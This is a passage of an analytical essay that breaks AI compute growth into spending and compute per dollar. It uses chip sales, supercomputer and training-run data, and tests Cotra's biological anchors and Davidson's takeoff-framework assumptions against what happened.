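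Hyperscalers can't keep shifting capex toward chips for long. The share spent on chips has to stay well below 100%, because chips need servers, buildings and power equipment. Raising that share from 14% to 33% would have more than doubled chip spending even if capex hadn't grown. Raising it to 66% would double chip spending again, but leave only a third of capex for everything else hyperscalers build. Once the share stops rising, their chip spending can grow only as fast as their capex. The same limit doesn't apply to other buyers, such as specialized AI cloud companies, which can enter the market with new money.

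### Why the shares don't show what caused the growth

All of these splits show how much each factor rose, but not what would have happened to compute if one factor had stayed the same.

The split between spending and cheaper compute depends partly on how Nvidia prices its chips. If Nvidia had sold the same H100s to the same buyers for $20,000 throughout, roughly what the chip would have sold for at the B200's markup, total compute would have been the same every year. But spending would have been much lower in 2023 and 2024, so it would have grown 6.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 instead of fivefold. Spending's share of the growth in compute would then have been 76% instead of 65%. About ten points of the split therefore reflect Nvidia's pricing rather than the number or quality of its chips.

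Scarcity also limits what an extra dollar can buy. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025. If factories are already making as many chips as they can, higher bids mostly affect who gets the chips and at what price. Production rises later, once suppliers have built new capacity. Supply was tight again in 2026. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for the tokens AI models process appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI reports that by May, rental prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, so a company renting the same chips got about 23% less compute per dollar. For that period, a split based on rental prices would attribute more of the growth to spending than one based on purchase prices.

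Better chips can also cause higher spending. How much depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of compute rise when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity were 1.5 and supply could keep up, the 2.4-fold gain in compute per dollar from 2023 to 2025 would by itself have raised spending about 1.5-fold, because cheaper compute makes more uses worthwhile. Better chips would then have caused 52% of the growth in compute, compared with their accounting share of 35%. With an elasticity of 0.5, cheaper compute would have reduced spending, and better chips would have caused 17% of the growth. The two shares are equal only if the elasticity is exactly 1. The sales data can't reveal the elasticity because demand for AI was also growing for many other reasons.

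Spending can also improve chips. Large orders pay for the design of the next generation and give suppliers a reason to build factories for it. Nvidia spreads the cost of designing a chip over all the units it sells, so a design that would lose money in a small market can be profitable in a large one. Some of the gain counted under compute per dollar in the 2025 split may therefore have come from money spent on H100s in 2023. In Davidson's model, spending on hardware research similarly leads to better hardware.

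The split between spending and better hardware also depends partly on how you count the higher price of newer chips. Spending on chips is the number of chips times their average price. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, the January data imply that Nvidia sold 2.6 times as many chips at 1.4 times the average price, in nominal dollars. The average chip was 2.7 times as fast at 8-bit operations. If you split the growth between spending and compute per dollar, spending accounts for 68%. If you split it between the number of chips and the speed of each chip, the number of chips accounts for 49%. The shares differ because the first method counts the higher price per chip as more spending and the second leaves it out. The first split is more useful for questions about budgets, and the second for questions about factory capacity.

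## Does the split look the same for the largest training runs?

Spending accounts for more of the growth in the largest training runs than in AI compute as a whole. Its share is 70–80% in most estimates, compared with about 65% for all the AI compute added from 2023 to 2025. The estimates for training runs are rougher than those for chip sales because they are based on a few dozen models and computer systems, and most of the data end before Blackwell chips became common.

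Training runs need their own split because Cotra and Davidson both forecast the largest single run, which can grow faster than the world's supply of chips. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If all the world's AI chips in mid-2025 had worked for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would have done about 300 times as much computation. So a developer's largest run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a long time if the developer uses a larger share of the stock or trains for longer. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4 to 6), while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

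### The leading AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The dataset includes systems on a single campus that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they started running. It covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because companies publish little about what they own. The growth rates below come from 57 systems that were among the ten fastest known when they started running.

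| Measure | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1 |

Hardware cost in constant dollars doubled about every 13 months, which is growth by a factor of 1.9 a year. This cost covers chips, servers and networking, but not buildings. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.3 a year, close to the long-run trend for single chips. Spending accounted for log 1.9 ÷ log 2.5, or 70%, of the growth in performance. That share would be 64% at the low end of the interval for cost growth and 81% at the high end.

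The number of chips accounts for only half of the growth. Spending accounts for more than half because hardware cost per chip also rose by about 19% a year, as builders moved to newer, more expensive chips.

The weakest part of this calculation is the cost data. Pilz and colleagues think 90% of their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true cost. Random errors of that size partly average out over dozens of systems, but a bias that changed over time would not. The early leaders were mostly government machines, and they note that public projects often get larger discounts. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, cost about $200 million. Colossus, the xAI system that led in March 2025, cost about $7 billion and was 57 times as fast. Based on those two systems alone, spending's share would be 88%. If a government discount made Summit unusually cheap for its speed, some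 of the apparent growth in spending comes from the loss of that discount.

Measuring performance at 16 bits also raises spending's share of the growth, because it leaves out the gain from 8-bit arithmetic, which required no extra money. The performance of company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year at 16 bits and 3.0-fold when Pilz and colleagues used each chip's fastest format.

### Chips, speed and training time

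The growth of supercomputers is only an indirect guide to the growth of training runs, because a supercomputer can have much more computing power than the runs it hosts use. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, assuming that chips reach 40% of their peak speed during training.

Epoch AI has split the growth in the largest runs' training compute into three factors. It fitted a separate trend to each factor, using 63 models published since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The table gives each factor's trend and its log share of the growth.

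| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three growth rates multiply to about 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth Epoch finds by measuring training compute directly. The two figures differ because many models lack data on at least one factor. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Developers may also have gotten chips to run closer to their peak speed, but Epoch has data on this for only 22 models. If the slight upward trend in those models is real, it accounts for about 7% of the growth. The shares also depend on which models count as frontier. If only the five largest models at each date count, instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for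 48% of the growth.

Spending's share is larger than the 40% for chips, because newer chips cost more and training time costs money too. During a longer run, the developer either pays rent on the chips for longer or can't use them for anything else. More chips and longer runs together multiplied chip-hours by 2.6 a year, which accounts for 73% of the growth. That would be spending's share if the price of a chip-hour had stayed constant. If the price had risen 19% a year, as hardware cost per chip did in the supercomputer data, spending's share would be 87%. The 87% is probably too high, because chips improved faster in the supercomputer data than in Epoch's.

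A run's cost can also grow faster than the cost of the machine because training runs are getting longer. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest runs got 1.4 times as long each year. With hardware costs growing 1.9-fold a year, spending per run would grow about 2.7-fold and compute per run 3.5-fold, so spending would account for 78% of the growth in compute instead of 70%.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this pace. By 2030 they would last about 16 months, and a developer that waited for better chips and algorithms could start later and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow the growth of training compute after 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but that would require a larger cluster rather than more time on an existing one.

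### What the largest runs cost

Epoch AI's direct estimates show training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. If both trends cover the same years, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute, or 70–90% across the confidence interval for compute growth.

An older cost trend gives spending a lower share. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Combined with the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute since 2018, that would put spending's share at 61%. But it would also mean that compute per dollar rose about 74% a year, much faster than any estimate for the chips themselves. The two trends start in different years and cover different models, so I give this figure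 less weight than the others.

Growth has been uneven from model to model. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of compute and cost, in 2023 dollars. To estimate a run's cost, Epoch spreads the price of the cluster over its working life and counts only the months the run used.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $2 million | 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
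| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $40 million | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $30 million | 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute grew 24-fold and cost grew 12.5-fold, so spending accounts for 80% of the growth. Epoch rounds its cost estimates, so the true share could be from 73% to 87% even if those estimates are right. Compute per dollar rose by about 32% a year.

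The split varies much more when Gemini is included between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Google used more than twice as much compute for Gemini as OpenAI had for GPT-4, at a lower estimated cost, probably because it trains on its own TPUs and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. From Gemini to Grok 4, cost rose 17-fold and compute rose tenfold, which puts spending's share of the growth above 100%. Over a short period, the split may depend more on which company trained the largest model than on progress in hardware.

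The $500 million figure for Grok 4 also understates the money xAI needed to train it. The 200,000-chip Colossus cluster cost about 14 times as much, and a company that owns its cluster has to pay for all of it in advance, though it can use the chips for other work afterward.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was another of the largest models of early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of $400–500 million, similar to Grok 4's.

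There is no comparable public estimate for 2026. Larger runs than Grok 4 have very likely taken place, but developers disclose so little that it probably remains the largest known. Extending Epoch's trends by one year from Grok 4 gives 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and about $1.8 billion by July 2026. An estimate based on available hardware is a little lower. The largest data center at the end of 2025 had the computing power of 470,000 H100s. In 100 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it could have done about 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would cost $1.6 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. A reasonable guess for the largest run of 2026 is therefore 1–2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, at a cost of $1–2 billion. The low end allows for a developer that didn't use the whole site.

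### Data centers and lab budgets since 2024

More recent data are available for data centers than for training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Its successor, Colossus 2, is now the largest, with the equivalent of an estimated 1.5 million. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days.

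This growth is faster than Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Extending their trend, they projected that the leading system in June 2026 would have the computing power of 500,000 H100s. By the end of May, Meta's Prometheus site had reached the equivalent of about 760,000.

The growth may slow from here. The largest site that Epoch expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies that the largest site will grow about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2's current size. Other companies could still announce a larger site, but gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so construction has probably already started on any site that will be larger than Hyperion by then. Developers can also spread a single run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Pilz and colleagues.

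A rough estimate for recent data centers gives a similar split to the older supercomputer data. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of OpenAI's largest site in Texas at $31.2 billion for about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues assume that the building and its equipment cost about $10 billion per gigawatt, which would leave $23 billion for hardware at Abilene. Compared with Colossus in March 2025, Abilene has 5.1 times the compute for 3.3 times the hardware spending, so spending accounts for 73% of the growth. If buildings now cost $15 billion per gigawatt, spending's share would be 61%. Abilene uses Blackwell chips, so this comparison includes the hardware gains that most training-run estimates miss.

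The AI developers' own budgets have grown at a similar pace. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

OpenAI is the only one of these labs with a clear record of its capacity. It reported using about 0.2 gigawatts of data center power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from these figures that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years. If OpenAI's spending tripled each year, higher spending accounts for 78% of that growth.

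Anthropic's spending is a less reliable guide to its compute because it has been buying in a tight market. This year it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all of its compute in 2025, and that the price may include a large premium. If so, some of the growth in Anthropic's spending went to higher prices instead of more compute.

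### How much of the world's compute goes to training?

The five largest frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch's estimates in H100-equivalents. The last column is based on about 16 million H100-equivalents running, assuming chips take three months to install.

| Lab | Compute used | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
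| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If installation took six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the five labs' share would be about half. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for other purposes, such as recommending content, and Google rents chips to cloud customers.

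The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's stock only while their share of it can still rise. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did too, and Epoch estimates this would require capex to more than double every year, even with better chips.

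Labs use most of their compute to serve customers, run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release, rather than for the training runs that produce their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million, or 7% of the total, went to the final training runs of released models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development.

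Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with 10% at OpenAI. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of computation is probably higher because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

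Because final runs are a small part of the total, a lab could make its largest run several times bigger without getting more chips, by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. It can also add chips without making its largest run bigger. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI found that the growth of training runs had slowed while companies kept building data centers.

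## What did Cotra's biological anchors report assume, and what happened?

In 2020, Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. At the compute per dollar she projected, this sum would buy 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Grok 4's training run, the largest known of 2025, cost about half as much and used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Her implied compute figure was nearly right because she overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar by similar factors.

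Spending and hardware are only part of the biological anchors model. Cotra also estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with biology such as the computation a human brain does during childhood. She spent most of her time on that estimate and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that introduced the report, that many other inputs weren't pinned down well.

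### The assumptions and the reasons for them

These are the model's central values for spending and hardware, in 2020 dollars.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Compute per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP |
| Doubling time of compute per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Ceiling on compute per dollar | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost from 2025 | 2 years |
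| Cap on that cost | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year |

The 2.5-year doubling time for hardware is a compromise between two trends. Compute per dollar had doubled every 3–4 years from 2008 to 2018, but every 1–2 years for decades before that. Cotra thought the recent slowdown was probably more informative and might reflect diminishing returns in chipmaking. She assumed somewhat faster progress than the recent trend because the earlier one had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes in hardware type. An adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a big improvement on the V100.

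She checked this against a list of improvements she could foresee. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, together they raise compute per dollar 144-fold over about 20 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3 and designs specialized for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 comes from cheaper chips, because once designs change more slowly, companies can spread development costs over more units, cut prices and produce at larger scale. At a steady 2.5-year doubling, compute per dollar would reach the ceiling around 2078, so the ceiling is irrelevant to the record so far.

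Cotra estimated spending by asking how much an AI company could raise if it thought it could train a transformative model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the reasoning. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and a large tech company could perhaps borrow 10–50% of a market value close to $1 trillion. Cotra concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by 2040. The whole project would cost 2–10 times as much as the compute for the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

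That ratio has proved fairly accurate. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on the final training runs of released models, which is the top of Cotra's range even without counting salaries.

Spending would have to double every 2.26 years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. Cotra rounded this to two years, while Hadshar's comparison lists 2.5. At a constant rate, $1 billion would grow to $181 billion by 2040 with a two-year doubling time, but only to $64 billion with a 2.5-year one. In Cotra's model, however, growth slows as spending nears the cap.

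Cotra based the cap on two government megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's US GDP over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. She assumed that a single training run could cost up to 1% of GDP.

### From $1 million to $1 billion in five years

The two-year doubling time starts only in 2025, and Cotra expected much faster growth until then. When she wrote, the most expensive published run was for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, at about $1 million. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending to double every six months, or grow fourfold a year. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google.

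Cotra also thought it quite likely that a training run costing at least $20 million would finish by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. No known run reached either milestone in time. GPT-3 cost $2–5 million, depending on the estimate, and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, cost only about $40 million. However, Cotra expected the most expensive runs to be for unreleased models, using 2–8 times AlphaStar's compute, so some may not be publicly known.

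Spending then closed much of the gap with Cotra's forecast. Grok 4's cost of $500 million is about $425 million in 2020 dollars, less than half of Cotra's central figure but more than the $300 million in her conservative scenario.

Whether $1 billion was too high also depends on what counts as the cost of a run. *Report on frontier model training* counts all the hardware a developer needs for the run. It argues that multi-year rental contracts are more like mortgages than rentals because they last about as long as the hardware. By that standard, Grok 4 cost $7 billion, the price of the whole Colossus cluster, and Cotra's number was far too low. But she was estimating the price of the compute that one run uses, so the smaller figure, which covers only that compute, is the fairer comparison.

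### Growth rates against the record

The next table converts Cotra's assumptions to yearly growth factors and sets them beside the record.

| | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | 3.98× | 1.32× | 5.25× | 83% |
| Cotra, from 2025 | 1.41× | 1.32× | 1.87× | 56% |
| Largest runs since 2020 | 3.5× | 1.43× | 5× | 78% |
| All AI compute added, 2023 to 2025 | 2.24× | 1.54× | 3.45× | 65% |

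The largest runs should be compared with Cotra's path to 2025, which matches well on both spending and cheaper compute. She expected spending to account for 83% of the growth, or 78–82% if the starting point is the $2–8 million she guessed unreleased runs had cost. Under Epoch AI's trends, the share is 78%.

In a 2025 report card that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on, John Crox found that Cotra underestimated growth in effective compute. Her projection of physical compute was about right up to 2025, so for those years she must have mostly underestimated algorithmic progress.

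The split of 56% from spending and 44% from cheaper compute describes what Cotra expected after 2025. With Hadshar's 2.5-year doubling time for spending, the split would be even. Comparing it with earlier years shows how sharp a slowdown Cotra expected, but doesn't test her forecast. Total AI compute added grew much faster from 2023 to 2025 than her 1.87-fold a year, and faster growth in spending accounts for about three quarters of the gap. For the largest training runs, it accounts for more than 90%. Growth in compute per dollar would have to slow only a little to match her assumption of a doubling every 2.5 years, which is already the long-run trend for GPUs.

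There is no sign of the slowdown yet. Hyperscaler capex is forecast to rise by well over half in 2026, and Nvidia's data center revenue has been doubling. The largest training run may also now cost as much as Cotra assumed. Her assumptions put it at $1.4 billion in 2026, and extending Epoch's cost trend from Grok 4 gives about $1.5 billion in 2020 dollars by July. The second figure is only an extrapolation, since no developer has disclosed a run of that size.

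If spending per training run keeps growing at the recent rate, it will reach Cotra's cap of 1% of US GDP, now about $300 billion, much sooner than she expected. At the two-year doubling she assumed, starting from $1 billion in 2025, a run would reach the cap in the early 2040s, even if growth didn't slow near it. At 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's cost, a run would reach it around the end of 2030. Growth will probably have to slow before then, because a run at the cap would cost more than all the AI chips sold in 2025.

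### How much compute does a dollar buy?

The growth rate Cotra assumed for compute per dollar has held up well, but her estimate of the level is much harder to check. Published figures for the mid-2020s differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things.

An H100 shows why. Its peak speed is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Suppose it costs $30,000 and lasts four years, or 1.26 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. Running at full speed the whole time, it would do 1.26 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar.

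No training run gets that much. Cotra assumed that chips reach a third of their peak speed, which lowers the figure to 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

The chip also needs other equipment and energy. Cottier and colleagues found that server components made up 15–22% of the cost of developing leading models, the network linking the servers 9–13%, and energy 2–6%. Chips and staff were the two largest items. If each made up half of the remainder, every dollar spent on chips would need about one more dollar for servers, networking and energy, which halves the figure again.

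Renting is even more expensive. A chip running at a third of its peak speed performs 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, so at $3 an hour, a dollar buys 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

| What the dollar pays for | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| An H100 at full speed for four years | 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| The same chip at a third of full speed | 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| The same, with servers, networking and energy | 0.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
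| A rented H100 at $3 an hour and a third of full speed | 0.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The last row equals Cotra's 2020 projection for 2025, and the top row is more than ten times higher. So someone using the same chip for the comparison could conclude that she was right or that she was far too pessimistic. Other choices widen the range further. Counting 8-bit operations doubles every row, and assuming a two-year lifetime halves the top two. Converting to 2020 dollars raises every row by roughly a fifth.

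These choices don't affect the growth rate as long as they stay the same from year to year. But comparing a rental price from 2020 with a purchase price from 2025 will overstate progress by several years.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra concluded that her estimate of compute per dollar had been too low, and multiplied it by almost ten. She had based it on the V100, but the A100, which came out just after her report, provided 2–3 times as much compute per dollar. She had also assumed a rental price of about $1 an hour, but big companies pay 2–3 times less. Developers had also learned to run chips at about half of peak speed instead of a third. Using 2.5 for each of the two ranges, the combined increase is 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4 times. The projection for 2025 rose from 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar, and the 2.5-year doubling time stayed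 the same.

Cotra's revised projection of compute per dollar was too high for the largest known training run, Grok 4. That run got about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar in 2020 dollars, which is three times her first projection and a third of her revised one.

The revision also meant that her errors, which had happened to offset each other, no longer did. At the new level, a $1 billion run would use 3.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, nearly eight times as much as Grok 4. Cotra said that a $1 billion run by 2025 now seemed a little less likely because tech companies' share prices had fallen sharply, but Hadshar's comparison keeps $1 billion as her figure.

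In the model, cheaper compute makes transformative AI arrive sooner, and it was one of several reasons Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. Another was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, rather than nearly everything a remote worker can do.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model, though only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

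The ranges below run from the superforecasters' typical 5th percentile to their typical 95th.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters' median | Range | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10–70 million | $500 million (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7–11.2 years | 7 months (since 2020) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6–7.5 years | 2.5 years (since the early 2010s) |

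GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament closed and cost $40 million, already more than the median spending forecast for the end of 2024. Grok 4 came out about six months after that date and cost 14 times the median. Cotra's figure, by contrast, was too high by a factor of about two.

The superforecasters' long-run forecast looks even worse. Their median of $35 million, doubling every 8.4 years, reaches about $300 million in 2050, and Grok 4's cost had already passed that in 2025. Even their most aggressive inputs give only about $1 billion by 2050, which is what Cotra expected for 2025.

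Most forecasters had plausible reasons at the time to predict lower spending. Training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, and Meta and Google were cutting budgets. New research suggested that models needed more data instead of more parameters, and developers seemed to be running out of text. Most forecasters therefore started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. The few who predicted high spending started from what companies could afford, as Cotra had.

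The data available then also suggested slower growth than Cotra's, though much faster than the forecasts. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. It found that costs for large systems since late 2015 grew about 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.5. An 8.4-year doubling time means growth of only 9% a year, well below that interval.

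Many of the hardware forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, and some predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. Their median forecast for 2024 works out to 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar. The question covered only the price of a processor, and on that basis an H100 provided about six times as much. The forecast happens to match the H100's figure once one-third utilization and overheads are included.

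Together, the superforecasters' growth rates imply that spending would account for 33% of the growth in compute for the largest runs and cheaper hardware for 67%. The actual split was close to the reverse, with spending accounting for most of the growth.

The model's output depends heavily on these inputs. With Cotra's own values, the chance that a developer could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 is about 46%. Hadshar finds that with the superforecasters' medians, the chance drops to about 20% and the median date moves to around 2090. The doubling time of spending, which the superforecasters predicted least accurately, causes more of the difference than any other input they forecast. The superforecasters were not endorsing the model, however, and when asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with about 35% from the model with their inputs.

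### Early objections

Before the tournament, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argued that the hardware forecast was too optimistic. Compute prices had recently halved only about every 3.5 years. The comment projected that this pace would continue or slow further as chips approached physical limits, and gave only a 20% chance that progress would speed up and stay fast for decades.

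So far, Cotra's rate has been closer. One reader predicted at the time, roughly correctly, that specialized chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic would probably make compute for AI improve faster than compute in general, at least for a while. But precision can't go much lower, and part of Blackwell's gain in compute per dollar over the H100 came from a smaller markup. A few good years are weak evidence about a trend that Cotra extended for 50 years.

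Another objection in the same critique was that Cotra used a single value for each growth rate, so her final probabilities left out her uncertainty about hardware, spending and algorithms. This objection has held up better, since within five years her figures for run cost and compute per dollar were each off by a factor of two to three. The errors happened to cancel, but they could just as easily have compounded. In the critique, the extra uncertainty was a reason to put less weight on the model's dates, but as a reader pointed out, it makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

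Another reply questioned whether hardware can keep improving at all once spending slows. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. One factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080, close to when compute per dollar would reach its ceiling in Cotra's forecast. Output per factory has also risen, which has kept the cost of each chip fairly stable. But a company still has to pay for a whole factory, and smaller ones are less efficient.

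If that argument is right, spending and compute per dollar are not separate inputs, because cheaper compute depends on a chip market that keeps growing. In Cotra's model, compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years regardless of spending on chips. She wrote in her 2022 update that hardware progress should instead depend on investment in research, as it does in Davidson's framework.

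## What did Davidson's takeoff framework assume, and what happened?

Davidson expected world spending on AI compute to grow about 25% a year, even once investors wanted as many chips as they could get. From 2023 to 2025 it grew about 120% a year. His forecast for the largest training run was closer because he expected that run to use a fast-growing share of the world's compute, which made up for much of his error on spending.

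The framework estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson's best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The estimate therefore depends on how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows.

### The chain of assumptions

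Davidson splits the physical compute of the largest run into three factors:

largest run = world spending on compute × share of the world's compute used in that run × compute per dollar

Each factor grows at one rate before "wake-up" and another after it. Wake-up is the point at which governments, investors and tech companies realize that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. The table gives each rate as a yearly multiplier.

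| | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| World spending | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| Share used in the largest run | 1.7× | 3×, until it reaches a cap |
| Compute per dollar | 1.26× | 1.26×, then gradually faster |
| Compute in the largest run | 2.7× | 4.7×, then 1.6× after the cap |

The first two pre-wake-up rates come from forecasts for 2022 to 2030 in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*. He guessed that world spending would grow about fivefold over those eight years and that the cost of the largest run would grow 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion. That run's share of the world's compute would then rise 80-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. If wake-up hadn't come by 2030, the share would stop rising until wake-up came.

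The framework caps a single training run at about 10% of the computation the world's chips could do in a year. A developer could reach that cap by using 30% of the chips for four months. World spending on compute can grow to 10% of world output, so a single run could eventually cost about 1% of world output. In the simulations, AI usually automates all cognitive tasks before training runs get that expensive.

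### Threefold a year, or 72%?

Davidson's summary describes the growth of the share after wake-up as "3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but these are different rates. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, and a continuous rate of g multiplies a quantity by e<sup>g</sup> in a year. A rate of 72% therefore means growth by a factor of 2.05, while tripling requires a rate of 110%.

The full report gives 75% in its summary of the spending estimates, but 110% in the section that derives the number. Davidson describes the 110% rate as a tenfold increase about every two years. He therefore argued for roughly threefold growth a year, and the lower figures are probably left over from an earlier draft. At 72%, the largest run would grow 3.2-fold a year after wake-up instead of 4.7-fold.

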